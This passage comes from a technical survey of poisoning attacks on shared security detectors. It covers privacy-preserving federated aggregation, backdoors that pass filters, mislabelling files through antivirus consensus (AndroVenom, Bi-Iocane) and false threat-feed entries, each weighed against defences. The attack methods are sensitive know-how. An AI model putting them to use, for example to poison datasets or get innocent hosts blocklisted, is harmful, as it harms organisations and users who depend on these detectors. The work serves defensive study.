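Their system also takes time and can cost money. Combining the models took at least 0.47 seconds, compared with 0.33 for Krum and 0.03 for plain averaging. It took about nine seconds with the public Ethereum ledger's 12-second interval between entries. At April 2024 prices, a run on Ethereum would have cost $13 with three members and $79 with ten, because the number of opinions grows with the square of the membership. The delay and fees seem acceptable for companies that train a detector once a week. A private ledger would avoid the fees, but ten companies under contract could probably get most of the same benefit by each keeping a copy of a signed log.

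Bouchiha and Blanc's design can also run on a ledger, which stores fingerprints of the updates so nobody can replace them later. But the design assumes that the computers that evaluate the updates are secure. If an attacker controlled those computers, the ledger would permanently store false reputations.

### CrowdSec's community reports

CrowdSec, a French security company, uses trust scores in a service open to the public. Its software detects attacks on users' servers and reports the attacking internet addresses to the company, which combines the reports into a shared blocklist. CrowdSec says an installation earns trust by reporting consistently over time. It says it also compares reports with what its own honeypots observe, checks whether installations in different networks agree, and keeps a list of addresses known to be legitimate.

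The list of legitimate addresses works much like a set of test questions, since reporting one suggests that an installation is faulty or dishonest. It has the same weakness, because an attacker can avoid well-known addresses and report those of a small competitor. Requiring agreement between networks makes fake identities harder to use, since the attacker needs machines in many places, but someone with a botnet already has them. With this requirement, an address that attacks only one organization may also never reach the shared list, even if that organization's report is correct.

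In one respect, trust scores are better suited to this kind of service than to a jointly trained model. Each report is about a specific address, so others can check it and the company can later withdraw it. An attacker also can't keep an address off the list by staying silent, because other members can still report it.

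## Can updates be checked for poisoning while they stay private?

A coordinator can check the size and direction of an update without seeing the update itself, but many backdoors pass these checks. Members want to hide their updates because an update reveals a lot about the data used to compute it, but robust aggregation requires examining each update individually.

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, give the example of a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word. Some of its parameters change only if the user has typed a particular word, so anyone who reads the update can tell which words the user typed. Updates to a detector could similarly show a coordinator which attacks each member is facing. Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026), in *PVBRF-ID*, used the updates of ten simulated oilfield sites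 to guess which kinds of traffic were unusually common at each site. Their top three guesses included the most over-represented kind 70% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation hides the updates and reveals only their sum. In the basic version, each pair of sites agrees on a secret random number, which one site adds to its update and the other subtracts. The arithmetic wraps around at 100 in this example, like a clock.

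| Site | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +61 (with B), +20 (with C) | 84 |
| B | 5 | −61 (with A), +72 (with C) | 16 |
| C | 4 | −20 (with A), −72 (with B) | 12 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 112, which wraps to 12 |

Each number sent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, so the coordinator can't learn anything about the 3 from A's 84. A real model needs a separate mask for every parameter, and the two sites can generate all of these masks from one short shared key.

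If C loses its connection, its masks stay in the sum, and the coordinator gets 0 instead of 8. To prevent this, members in Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol hold pieces of one another's keys, which the remaining members can use to remove the leftover masks. The protocol still works if up to a third of the members drop out.

Suppose C poisons its update by using 40 instead of 4. It sends 48, which looks as random as 12 did. The sum rises to 48, but the coordinator can't tell which site caused this. Because it never has the individual values, it can't calculate a median, run Krum or even measure the length of each update, which is the simplest defence against model replacement.

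### Proofs about a hidden update

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) restores the length check. Each client sends a commitment to its update. The client can't change the update afterwards and the coordinator can't read it, but the coordinator can add the commitments together and open only the total. The client also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the update's length is within a public limit and reveals nothing else about it. Honest clients shorten their updates to fit the limit.

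Members have to trust the coordinator to run the checks properly, but they don't have to trust it with their data as long as not too many other members collude with it.

For large models, the proofs take a long time to produce and add a lot of data to send. With 262,000 parameters, a client on a fast machine needed 157 seconds to produce its proof and sent 75 MB, 72 times the size of the plain update. Both the time and the data grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a small intrusion detector with 2,300 parameters, like the one in PVBRF-ID, would need less than two seconds and under 1 MB.

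Lycklama and colleagues can reduce the work when the limit applies to each parameter separately. The coordinator checks a random sample of parameters, which it chooses after the client has committed to all of them. If 0.5% of the 262,000 parameters break the limit, a sample of about 1.4% will miss them all only once in a hundred million attempts. But a client that puts an extreme value in a single parameter would escape the same check about 98.6% of the time, and Bulyan was designed to stop this kind of attack.

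*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) supports any public test that examines one update at a time. The members check one another's proofs, which works if fewer than about a third of them are malicious. EIFFeL removes invalid updates and continues the round, whereas RoFL has to abandon a round if a client's masks are inconsistent, so one dishonest member in a federation of ten could stop RoFL's training round after round. Neither system is designed for the median or Krum, which compare updates with one another.

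### Two servers or a sealed processor

Alternatively, each site can split its update into two random-looking shares and send one to each of two servers. An update of 3 might become 58 and 45, which add up to 103, or 3 modulo 100. Each server can add up the shares it receives from all sites, and by exchanging a few masked messages, the servers can also calculate the lengths of the updates and the distances between them.

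*ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to enforce a length limit, and does so up to 305 times faster than RoFL. The updates stay private as long as one server is honest, but a single dishonest server can falsify the result. ELSA also tests each update separately. *ScionFL* (2022) argues that this is too weak against Min-Max, an attack that hides within the normal spread of honest updates, because catching it requires comparing updates with each other.

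Servers can make such comparisons if the members accept a larger leak. In *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (2020), two servers run an existing robust rule and learn only the distances between updates. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) does the same for Multi-Krum with one server by dividing the calculation among the members. The distances could show which members have similar data. This leak may be modest, since Aljumaily and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.24) between the similarity of two sites' whole updates and the similarity of their traffic.

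The two servers can read everything if they work together, so they need independent operators. Lycklama and colleagues report from conversations with industry that organizations have struggled to arrange this. Rathee and colleagues point to working examples, including the collection of usage statistics from Firefox. A federation of companies may find this easier than most groups would, because two of its members could run the servers.

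Trusted hardware avoids the need for a second operator. An enclave is an isolated area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read its data or alter the program running in it. The enclave produces a signed statement identifying the program it is running, and members check the signature using a key that the manufacturer has endorsed, as *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) explains. In *Papaya* (2021), the operators also publish the program's code, so anyone can rebuild the program and compare its fingerprint with the one in the statement.

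An enclave can decrypt the updates and apply any robust rule to them. *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning* (2020) uses one to detect faulty clients and combine the updates. The paper notes that enclaves run only on ordinary processors and have little protected memory. However, ten updates to a detector with 2,300 parameters take up less than 100 kB.

| Approach | Whom members must trust with their privacy | Robust rules it supports |
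|---|---|---|
| Masks alone | Enough other members not to collude with the coordinator | None that examine individual updates |
| Proofs to one coordinator | The same | Length limits, and at higher cost other tests of one update at a time |
| Proofs checked by members | About two thirds of the members | Any public test of one update at a time |
| Two servers | At least one of the servers | Length limits, comparison with a reference, and Krum if the servers may learn the distances |
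| Trusted hardware | The manufacturer and the published program | Any |

### PVBRF-ID

Aljumaily and colleagues built PVBRF-ID, a two-server system for intrusion detection at oilfield sites. One server might belong to the company's security centre and the other to a contractor. In each round, the servers compute a reference update from a small clean dataset, as in FLTrust. They then test, on the secret shares, whether each site's update is at most 3.5 times as long as the reference and whether the cosine of the angle between the two is at least −0.3. The test reveals one bit per site, indicating whether its update passed. The servers add up the accepted updates and publish the sum. Each site can verify that the servers included its accepted update, but not that they tested it honestly.

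A cosine threshold of −0.3 allows angles up to about 107 degrees, compared with 90 in FLTrust. Honest sites with unusual traffic need this tolerance. The servers rejected 16.5% of honest updates at a threshold of 0, compared with 0.9% at −0.3.

The experiments used publicly available traffic from industrial devices, which included 14 types of attack and was divided unevenly among ten simulated sites. The table gives the F1 score from ten runs, averaged with equal weight for each of the 15 classes of traffic. Sign-flipping sites reverse the sign of their update and multiply it by four. Adaptive attackers know both tests and the reference, and send an update of nearly the maximum length in a harmful direction that still passes the tests.

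| Method | No attack | Two sites flip signs | Two adaptive sites | Three adaptive sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.706 | 0.091 | 0.393 | 0.046 |
| Length limit only | 0.706 | 0.691 | 0.398 | 0.039 |
| Trimmed mean, reads updates | 0.690 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.597 |
| Multi-Krum, reads updates | 0.690 | 0.686 | 0.683 | 0.693 |
| PVBRF-ID | 0.708 | 0.696 | 0.645 | 0.571 |
| PVBRF-ID with clipping | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.665 | 0.641 |

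The length limit stopped the sign-flippers but not the adaptive attackers, so the comparison with the reference provided most of the protection. Systems that prove only length may therefore be vulnerable to adaptive attackers, although the limit here was loose, since honest updates were typically about 1.2 times as long as the reference. PVBRF-ID scored 0.571 against three adaptive sites, not far above the 0.536 of a site that trained alone. Clipping accepted updates to the length of the reference helped considerably.

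Label flipping by two sites only lowered federated averaging to 0.673, so a defence had little damage to prevent.

Multi-Krum did best against three attackers, but Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the adaptive attack to target PVBRF-ID. Multi-Krum also accepted only 41% of updates from the most unusual third of the sites, compared with 94% from the most typical third. PVBRF-ID accepted over 99% from both groups.

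The clean dataset was essential. When the servers used the previous round's aggregate as the reference instead, two adaptive attackers steered that aggregate until the servers rejected 85% of honest updates and the F1 score fell to 0.012.

The ten sites and two servers together sent about 1.8 MB per round, 19 times the upload for federated averaging, or an estimated 27 times with clipping. That is little for an office network but could be a problem for a remote wellhead with a radio link. The real overhead is uncertain because the researchers only simulated several of the cryptographic steps, including the comparison that produces the accept bit.

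### What one bit per round reveals

A stricter filter leaks more about the sites' data. Everyone can see whether the servers accepted a site's update in each of the 30 rounds, and a site that is often rejected probably has unusual data. With the length limit at 3.5 times the reference, the servers rejected so few honest updates that acceptance had almost no correlation with how unusual a site was (−0.04). With the limit at 1.5 times the reference, they accepted only 34% of updates from the most unusual third of sites, compared with 82% from the most typical third, and the correlation strengthened to −0.52.

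The bits might reveal more when combined with the published sums. If the servers accept a site in one round and reject it in the next, the difference between the two sums contains that site's update, obscured by changes in the other sites' updates. Aljumaily and colleagues haven't tested an attacker that combines the bits with the sums. A malicious site can also learn from the bits whether its last update passed, which helps it find the limits of the filter.

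### Clipping and noise

Differential privacy limits how much even the final model reveals about any one participant's data. In the simplest version, adding or removing one participant's data changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. Training usually achieves differential privacy by clipping each contribution and adding random noise.

If the differential privacy guarantee covers a whole site, it also limits how much that site can poison the model. Suppose a detector would have a 1% chance of ignoring some malware family without the attacker's site. With ε = 1, the site could multiply that chance by at most about 2.7, raising it to 2.7%. With ε = 17, the maximum factor is about 24 million, so the guarantee is meaningless. Even the strongest noise tested with PVBRF-ID gave an ε of about 17, so Aljumaily and colleagues describe the noise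 only as a heuristic defence.

Many systems protect single records instead of whole sites, and let the sites clip and add noise themselves. A malicious site can skip both steps. *PRECAD* (2021) has two servers verify the clipping on secret shares, so they learn only whether each update passes.

Adding privacy weakens detection mainly for rare attacks. Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, combined record-level privacy with the coordinate-wise median on ten simulated sites. The F1 score fell from 0.954 without privacy to 0.738 at ε = 1. At that setting, the detector caught 52.5% of the attacks in a class called Shellcode and one of the five worms in the test set, with or without malicious sites. These results used a learning rate adjusted to the noise. Without this adjustment, the F1 score was 0.007, so careless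 tuning can make privacy look far more damaging than it is.

Noise can also weaken a robust rule. In the seven-site example, if every honest site added noise with a typical size of 5, an attacker's −5 would no longer stand out. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) measured this effect in a banking and healthcare setting. Under attack, the F1 score was 0.393 with a trimmed mean and 0.119 with a trimmed mean and noise. It was 0.030 with plain averaging and 0.024 with noise but no trimmed mean, so noise alone provided no protection. Adding the noise after the robust rule would avoid this, but the members would then have to trust whoever adds it.

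### Why a backdoor can pass

In the backdoor tests on PVBRF-ID, two of the ten sites labelled attack traffic containing a trigger as normal. The attack success rate was 100%, the same as without a defence. The malicious updates were small and pointed in roughly the same direction as the reference, because the sites were also learning the ordinary task. The trimmed mean, which requires access to the updates, held the rate to 5%. PVBRF-ID reduced the rate to 15% with clipping, moderate noise and a limit on each parameter of the published sum, but this lowered F1 by 0.028.

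Lycklama and colleagues' experiments on images help explain why limits on update length fail. With a limit in place, one malicious client took part in every round, but its backdoor on common inputs stayed below a 10% success rate. A backdoor on rare inputs reached 50% success after 75 rounds on handwritten digits and after 500 rounds on photographs. As with other edge-case backdoors, honest clients had little data that would counteract it, so the malicious client didn't need an oversized update. Adding an artificial trigger to common inputs made them behave like rare ones.

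Even a proof that each gateway had run the training program correctly would not have exposed the poisoned traffic in the smart-home experiment, where clipping and noise also failed. The proof would also have to show that the training data were clean.

Lycklama and colleagues think such attacks are unlikely in large federations, where an attacker would need hundreds of thousands of devices to take part in enough rounds, but this reasoning doesn't apply to a federation of ten organizations. If such a federation later finds a backdoor, hidden updates also make it harder to identify the member responsible. Commitments could help, because the federation could require a suspected member to reveal the updates it committed to in earlier rounds.

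## Can the antivirus labels that detectors learn from be poisoned?

Organizations that learn from the same labelled files have no coordinator to inspect what each contributor sends. Their main protection is that antivirus engines assign the labels, so an outsider who uploads a file can't choose its label. Recent attacks get around this by altering files so that the engines mislabel them. Researchers have made harmless programs pass for malware on a real scanning service, but they have made malware pass for harmless only in the laboratory, with fewer engines.

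### From an upload to a training label

Malware researchers rely heavily on VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with more than 70 antivirus engines. Anyone can upload a file, and subscribers can download other people's files along with the verdicts. VirusTotal doesn't combine the verdicts into one label, and there is no standard way to do so, as *Maat* (2020) points out. Most researchers count the engines that flag a file and compare the count with a threshold *t*:

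label = malicious if at least *t* engines flag the file, otherwise benign

*Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained their labeling method, 82 labeled a file malicious if at least a set number of engines flagged it. Fifty of them set that number at 1, which lets a single mistaken engine decide the label. Of the 115 papers, 104 relied on verdicts from one point in time.

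The labels then spread through public datasets. EMBER, a collection of Windows files that researchers have used to train or test several well-known detectors, takes its labels from VirusTotal. Two other large collections, SOREL-20M and BODMAS, also use verdicts from several vendors. Someone who trains on such a dataset inherits its wrong labels even if they have never used the scanning service.

Dataset builders often get their benign examples from sources other than the scanning service, such as Google's app store or a moderated collection of Windows software. This makes it harder to hide malware among them, because a malicious file that no engine flags can enter the training data as benign only if the builder also takes benign files from the scanning service.

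### Verdicts that change

Zhu and colleagues also measured how stable the verdicts are. They chose 14,423 Windows files that were new to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018 and had 65 engines rescan them daily for 13 months. At least one engine had flagged about half of the files. The engines changed their verdicts 2.57 million times. Glitches, in which an engine changed a verdict and changed it back the next day, accounted for 68% of the changes. Most changes coincided with an update to the engine, but in 15% of cases the same version of an engine gave different verdicts on consecutive scans.

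A threshold removes most of this noise unless it is very low or very high. With a threshold of 1, the label changed at least once during the study for 41.6% of the files. With a threshold of 2, the share was only 3.1%, and it stayed below 10% for thresholds up to 31. It rose to 30.2% at a threshold of 40 and 45.0% at 50.

A stable label can still be wrong. Zhu and colleagues scrambled the code of two harmless programs, as software companies do to prevent copying, and submitted 80 scrambled versions. About three quarters of the engines flagged at least some of them, and about a quarter flagged more than 70%. Several engines with a good reputation flagged most of them. Separating these files from similarly scrambled ransomware with at least 95% precision required a threshold between about 45 and 55, which missed half of the ransomware. These files came from very few original programs, so the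 exact figures may not generalize, but many engines evidently treated the scrambling itself as a sign of malware.

### Engines that vote together

Counting engines also overstates the evidence, because some engines nearly always agree. Zhu and colleagues found five groups, with 16 engines in total, whose verdicts were almost identical over time. The largest group had six engines, and any two of them had nearly the same history of verdicts on about 98% of the files. Some groups are easy to explain, such as two products from one company or a vendor that uses another's engine. Some vendors also copy verdicts. Eugene Kaspersky, whose company competes with them, complained about this in *Darwinism in IT Security, Pt. 3* (2016).

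Suppose 60 engines each have a 1% chance of flagging a harmless file by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that five or more flag it is about 1 in 3,000. If six of the engines always give the same verdict, the chance rises to slightly more than 1 in 100. When five flags are enough to label a file malicious, an attacker who fools one engine in that group will probably get the harmless file mislabeled.

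The groups change over time, so a builder who counts each group as one vote would have to keep updating them. Joyce, Raff and Nicholas analyzed 25 million VirusTotal reports from a ten-year period in *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022). They found that direct links between engines, such as copying, explain less of the agreement than earlier research had assumed, and that the relationships between engines are highly volatile. They suggest giving each engine a weight that changes over time. VirusTotal also adds and removes engines, so a threshold that once gave accurate labels may stop doing so.

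Voting protects against mistakes that engines make separately, but even if the engines were independent, an attacker could cause many of them to make the same mistake. If someone puts a well-known piece of malware inside a harmless program, many engines will flag the program because they correctly recognize the malware.

### Why a small change can flip the label

Antivirus engines combine several methods but still rely heavily on signatures, which may match only a short pattern in the file. A learned detector usually works from features that summarize much of the file, such as how often each byte value occurs or which system functions the program uses. In a file of one million bytes, changing nine bytes can disrupt a signature, but it changes the frequency of any byte value by at most nine in a million.

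An attacker can exploit this difference by making copies of a target file, changing each one slightly so that the engines mislabel it, and uploading them. The learned detector then trains on files that look almost exactly like the target but have the opposite label. As a result, it misclassifies the target itself, which the attacker never modified. Unlike backdoors that rely on an added trigger, this attack also works on copies of malware already in circulation.

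As with other poisoning, a few mislabelled files can be enough to mislead a detector where correctly labelled examples are scarce. If only two correctly labelled training files closely resemble a harmless program, five copies of it labelled malicious outnumber them, and the detector will probably flag the program. With 45 such files, the five copies would make up only 10% of the similar files.

### AndroVenom

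*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025; published in an IEEE journal in 2026) describes AndroVenom, an attack that makes harmless Android apps look malicious. The attack adds a tiny, known malicious file to each app, in a part that common learned detectors don't examine. The file doesn't make the app do anything harmful, but antivirus engines recognize it.

The researchers added a malicious file to each of 160 apps and uploaded them to VirusTotal. Every app was flagged, on average by 13 of 62 engines. As a control, the researchers took apart and rebuilt 20,284 apps without adding a malicious file, and no engine flagged any of them. This is good evidence that the added file caused the detections. The verdicts also matched the malware family of that file, so an attacker could choose which family the app appears to belong to.

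In a second test, the researchers ran nine mobile antivirus products offline on the 19,067 altered apps they could install, and every app was flagged by at least one of them. The paper gives the average detection rate as 2%, which can't be right, because one detection per app out of nine products would already average 11%.

To avoid contaminating public data, Lan and colleagues simulated the attacks on learned detectors by assigning the false labels themselves. They trained the detectors on about 33,000 apps, half of them malware. In the untargeted attack, they relabelled randomly chosen harmless apps as malicious. The table shows how much malware each detector caught when it was allowed to flag 1% of harmless apps by mistake.

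| Detector | No poison | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 92.4% | 91.4% | 86.5% | 74.6% | 57.3% |
| Boosted decision trees | 96.5% | 96.0% | 95.1% | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| Neural network | 90.3% | 88.3% | 77.7% | 56.6% | 46.7% |
| Random forest, function-call sequences | 85.8% | 85.0% | 84.7% | 83.5% | 80.5% |
| Random forest, function-call graphs | 88.4% | 88.5% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 81.6% |

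The abstract's claim of denial of service with as little as 1% poison seems too strong. At that level, no detector in the table lost more than two percentage points. When the detectors could wrongly flag only 0.1% of harmless apps, the neural network's detection rate fell from 54.9% to 43.3%, though it varied widely between runs. The other detectors lost less than four points. Serious damage to most detectors would take thousands of poisoned apps.

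The targeted attack needed far fewer poisoned samples. Lan and colleagues targeted TikTok by adding between 5 and 1,000 variants of it, all labelled malicious, to the training data. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, just five variants (0.015% of the training data) made four of the five detectors flag the genuine TikTok app in every run. The fifth, a neural network, flagged it in 80% of runs. Overall detection of malware stayed about the same.

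At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, five variants succeeded in 80% to 90% of runs against the two random forests and in 60% against the neural network, but never against the boosted trees or the linear classifier. The boosted trees needed 500 variants before the attack always worked, and the linear classifier resisted even 1,000. These results are probably closer to what a commercial detector would face than those at a 1% rate, which would mean 10,000 false alarms in a store with a million harmless apps. The experiment had only one target, and the researchers created the variants by changing feature values rather than building apps.

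### Bi-Iocane

AndroVenom can only make harmless software look malicious, and it depends on detectors ignoring part of the app. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) presents Bi-Iocane, an attack on Windows detectors that can also make malicious software look harmless and doesn't require detectors to ignore part of the program. The attacker sees the antivirus engines' verdicts but knows nothing about the detector that will later learn from them.

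The researchers ran 13 antivirus engines on their own machines. When they attacked one engine at a time, they changed the verdict from malicious to benign for 91% of malware on average by altering about nine bytes per million. Against ten of the engines, they also changed the verdict from benign to malicious for 86% of harmless files on average. They found no reliable way to do this against the other three.

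To imitate a multi-scanner label, they then combined the 13 engines and labelled a file malicious if any of them flagged it. This rule makes it hard to get malware labelled harmless, since all 13 engines have to miss it, but easy to get harmless software labelled malicious. They chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless files as targets and added altered copies of each to a training set of about 169,000 files. They trained eight detectors of different designs on this set, and the table shows the average results.

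| Poisoned files per target | Share of training data, all 60 targets | Malware passed as benign | Harmless files flagged | Overall attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2% | 54.2% | 58.3% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 69.6% | 71.3% | 70.4% |
| 25 | 1.0% | 83.7% | 80.4% | 82.1% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 85.4% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 96.7% | 87.5% | 92.1% |

The paper reports 92.08% attack success with 0.06% poison per target, but the detectors in this test learned from poison for all 60 targets together, which made up 3.7% of the training data. An attacker with a single target would need much less. In separate tests with the WannaCry ransomware and a component of Kaspersky's antivirus software, about 100 poisoned files were enough to mislead all eight detectors. Combining engines helped surprisingly little, since the overall success rate was 97.9% with Microsoft Defender as the only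 source of labels.

Ordinary test results would not have revealed the attack, because the detectors' average F1 score fell only from 97.43% without poison to 97.37% with poison for all 60 targets.

All these success rates assume that the altered files have already received the wrong labels and that the victim has collected them. The attacker can't control which files the victim collects. If the victim samples one in every hundred uploaded files, the attacker has to upload about 10,000 to get 100 into the dataset. The attacker could automate the uploads, but they would be more conspicuous than one would expect from the 0.06% figure.

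### What happened on VirusTotal

Yang and colleagues also submitted 30 altered harmless files and 30 altered malicious ones to VirusTotal. The average number of engines that flagged the harmless files rose from 0 to 25.9. For the malicious files, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4, so many engines still flagged them.

The threshold determines whether either change flips the label. The next table applies four thresholds to the averages from both studies, although individual files would vary.

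| Threshold | Altered Android apps, harmless (13 detections) | Altered Windows programs, harmless (25.9) | Altered Windows malware (29.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 20 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 40 | Right | Right | Wrong |

Raising the threshold makes it harder to get harmless software labeled malicious but easier to get malware labeled benign. Few researchers use thresholds as high as 40. According to Yang and colleagues, a benign label usually requires few or no detections, and anyone following that rule would not have accepted the altered malware as benign.

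The VirusTotal test therefore confirmed only that an attacker can get harmless software labelled as malicious. Yang and colleagues estimate that changes aimed at about 70 engines would still alter only a tiny part of a malicious file, but they extrapolated from the 13 engines they could run themselves. VirusTotal's limits on queries prevented a fuller test. The laboratory result suggests that an attacker might be able to make a detector ignore a malware family, but it doesn't show that the attack works on a real service. The risk is greater if a dataset relies on one engine, or on a few that an attacker can also run locally.

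### Defences that look for suspicious examples

Yang and colleagues tested six existing defences against the strongest version of their attack. Five of them look for training files that stand out, for instance because of unusual features, and remove the most suspicious 5% of each class. With labels from all 13 engines, the attack success rate fell only from 92.1% to between 82.1% and 86.7%, depending on the defence. (The paper's averages differ from its results for individual detectors by up to 1.5 points, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

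Even so, the filters may have caught most of the poison. The attack succeeded 82% of the time with just 25 poisoned files per target, so a filter that removed three quarters of the 100 might have left it about as effective as it was in the test. A filter has to find nearly all the altered copies to stop the attack.

The sixth defence trains five models, each on a fifth of the training files, and combines them with the same voting method as the certified defences for federations. Its guarantee covers at most two poisoned files, but there were 100 per target, so each model probably learned from about 20 of them.

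Lan and colleagues tested a defence called Deep k-NN, which removes training files whose labels disagree with those of the most similar files. It has the same weakness as Krum, the aggregation rule that colluding attackers can exploit by sending identical updates. The poisoned copies resemble one another and all have the same false label, so each copy's label matches those of its neighbours. With 100 TikTok variants in the training data and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attack's success rate was still 90% or more against every detector.

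At the stricter false-alarm rate, Deep k-NN sometimes stopped the attack, but the detector then missed much more malware. For the random forest based on call graphs, Deep k-NN cut the attack's success rate from 100% to zero, but also cut the share of malware detected from 62.6% to 15.2%.

### Checks before the files enter the dataset

More promising defences check where a file came from, how its label changes and what the file does. Yang and colleagues recommend several of these checks but acknowledge that they haven't tested them against the attack.

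Delayed relabelling, or scanning a file again before using it for training, can expose malware that engines missed at first. IMDEA Software (2023) reported on a VirusTotal study in which about 600,000 files, or 0.3% of the samples, had no detections in their first scan but at least four in later ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that three scans on consecutive days would also remove most brief glitches.

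Waiting should help much less against defamation. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, engines got better at recognizing malware over about three months, but their false alarms on harmless files changed little. There is also no obvious reason why an engine's verdict would change if it correctly recognized a malicious file inside a harmless app.

Limiting how many files each account can contribute would stop one account from supplying a large share of the examples for any target. With a limit of ten files per account, an attacker who needed 100 files in the dataset would need at least ten accounts. As with fake identities in a reputation system, this is only a small obstacle unless accounts are hard to create. The limit also requires reliable information about who uploaded each file. It might be more practical to give anonymous uploads less weight than files from trusted partners.

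Removing near-duplicates targets the attack's mechanism more directly. The altered copies must closely resemble the target to change how the detector treats it, which also makes them easier to find. Judging by the results above, keeping only five copies per target would cut Bi-Iocane's success rate from 92% to about 56%. That is still high, and five variants were enough for most of the TikTok attacks. Real malware families also contain many near-copies, so a strict limit would remove useful examples. Reducing the combined weight of similar files might lose less information than deleting them.

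For well-known software, a better check is to look for nearly identical files with opposite labels, which Lan and colleagues propose as future work. A builder who has the official TikTok app could notice that several apps with almost the same features are labeled malicious, and investigate before training. The developer's digital signature can help identify the genuine app, because altering an app invalidates its signature. The builder could then put the genuine app on a list of trusted software, but would still need to examine the altered copies, since criminals also distribute malicious copies of popular apps.

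Behavioural analysis runs a file in an isolated environment and records what it does. A harmless app with an inactive malicious file inside should still behave harmlessly, and malware with a few changed bytes should still attack if it runs at all. Yang and colleagues didn't require their altered files to keep working, so a builder would also have to exclude files that fail to run, because broken malware would look harmless. Some malware also hides its malicious behaviour when it detects that it is being observed.

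Running every file may be impractical, as millions of new malware samples appear each month. A builder could concentrate on files whose labels change suddenly or on which the engines disagree. The altered files averaged 13 to 29 detections on VirusTotal, compared with 52 for the unaltered malware, so checking files in that middle range would have caught many of them. New malware often has few detections too, so the same check would cover many of the files that a detector most needs to learn from. Getting their labels right may make the check worthwhile even if nobody is attacking.

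## How do false indicators get into shared threat-intelligence feeds?

An attacker can get a false entry into a threat feed by faking the evidence behind it, reporting someone innocent or publishing an invented report. Subscribers usually receive an address or a domain name without that evidence, so an entry is harder to check than a multi-scanner label, which anyone who has the file can check by scanning it again. Other feeds may also copy the false entry, which makes it look confirmed.

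### From an entry to a block

| Entry | What a subscriber does with it | Effect of a false entry |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | The firewall drops traffic to and from it | Every service at that address becomes unreachable |
| Domain name | The DNS resolver, which looks up the address for a name, blocks or redirects the lookup | A legitimate site becomes unreachable |
| File hash, a fingerprint of a file's content | Security software blocks the file | A harmless program stops working |
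| Detection rule | The intrusion detector raises an alarm when traffic or a file matches | Analysts get false alarms |
| Written report | Analysts read it, or software extracts entries of the other kinds | Any of the above |

False indicators often enter shared feeds without human review. Common standards such as STIX and TAXII let organizations load threat intelligence automatically, and *Challenges and Opportunities of Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing* (2022) warns that attackers could exploit this automation. *Survey and Analysis of DNS Filtering Components* (2024) recommends carefully tuning and monitoring feeds, because false entries block legitimate domains.

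A subscriber can also use a feed to label training data, for example by marking all past connections to listed addresses as attacks. An attacker who gets a false entry into the feed can then flip labels in the subscriber's training data without having access to it. If the entry names a cloud service that accounts for 2% of a company's connections, 2% of the training data gets the wrong label.

For *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues collected 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight feeds of file hashes between December 2017 and July 2018. Of the address feeds, 21 listed at least one address belonging to a very popular website, such as GitHub, Dropbox or Bing. These were probably mistakes, but if feeds can list such well-known sites by accident, an attacker should have little trouble getting a small company listed.

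### Evidence that anyone can fake

Many feeds get their IP addresses from honeypots, but the sender of a packet can forge its source address. If a honeypot reports an address after a single packet, an attacker can get an innocent machine listed by forging one packet. Someone exploited this weakness against relays of the Tor anonymity network.

A full connection is much harder to fake because the honeypot replies to the claimed address, and the sender must show that it received the reply before it can try a password, for example. Many feeds contain entries that could not have passed this test. Li and colleagues found at least one unroutable address in 33 of the 47 feeds. Replies cannot reach these addresses because no network announces a route to them. In 13 feeds, more than 1% of the addresses were unroutable, including 1.5% in a feed of machines that had supposedly tried to guess passwords.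 Some spam feeds seem to list unroutable addresses deliberately, but in a password-guessing feed they suggest that nobody checks the evidence.

An attacker can also create real evidence that points to the wrong party. If malware contacts an innocent server, software that lists every address the malware contacts will include that server. Or the attacker can host malware on a content delivery network, which serves many websites from the same addresses. The listing is then accurate, but a subscriber who blocks the address also loses access to the other websites. One paid feed of malware addresses included 3,489 addresses from such networks.

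### Signatures that attackers help write

Attackers can corrupt automatically generated detection rules in a similar way. Polygraph, a research system from the mid-2000s, compared suspicious connections to find strings of bytes that every copy of a worm needs, then used those strings as the worm's signature. It reportedly still worked when up to 80% of the connections were random noise.

Deliberate noise was more damaging. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) presents an attack in which the worm sends a fake connection along with each real one. The fake looks suspicious and shares invented strings with its real partner, but lacks the strings the worm needs. Polygraph may then build a signature from the invented strings, or find that the connections have only ordinary protocol text in common. One fake for every real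 connection, or 50% noise, was enough to prevent Polygraph from reliably producing useful signatures.

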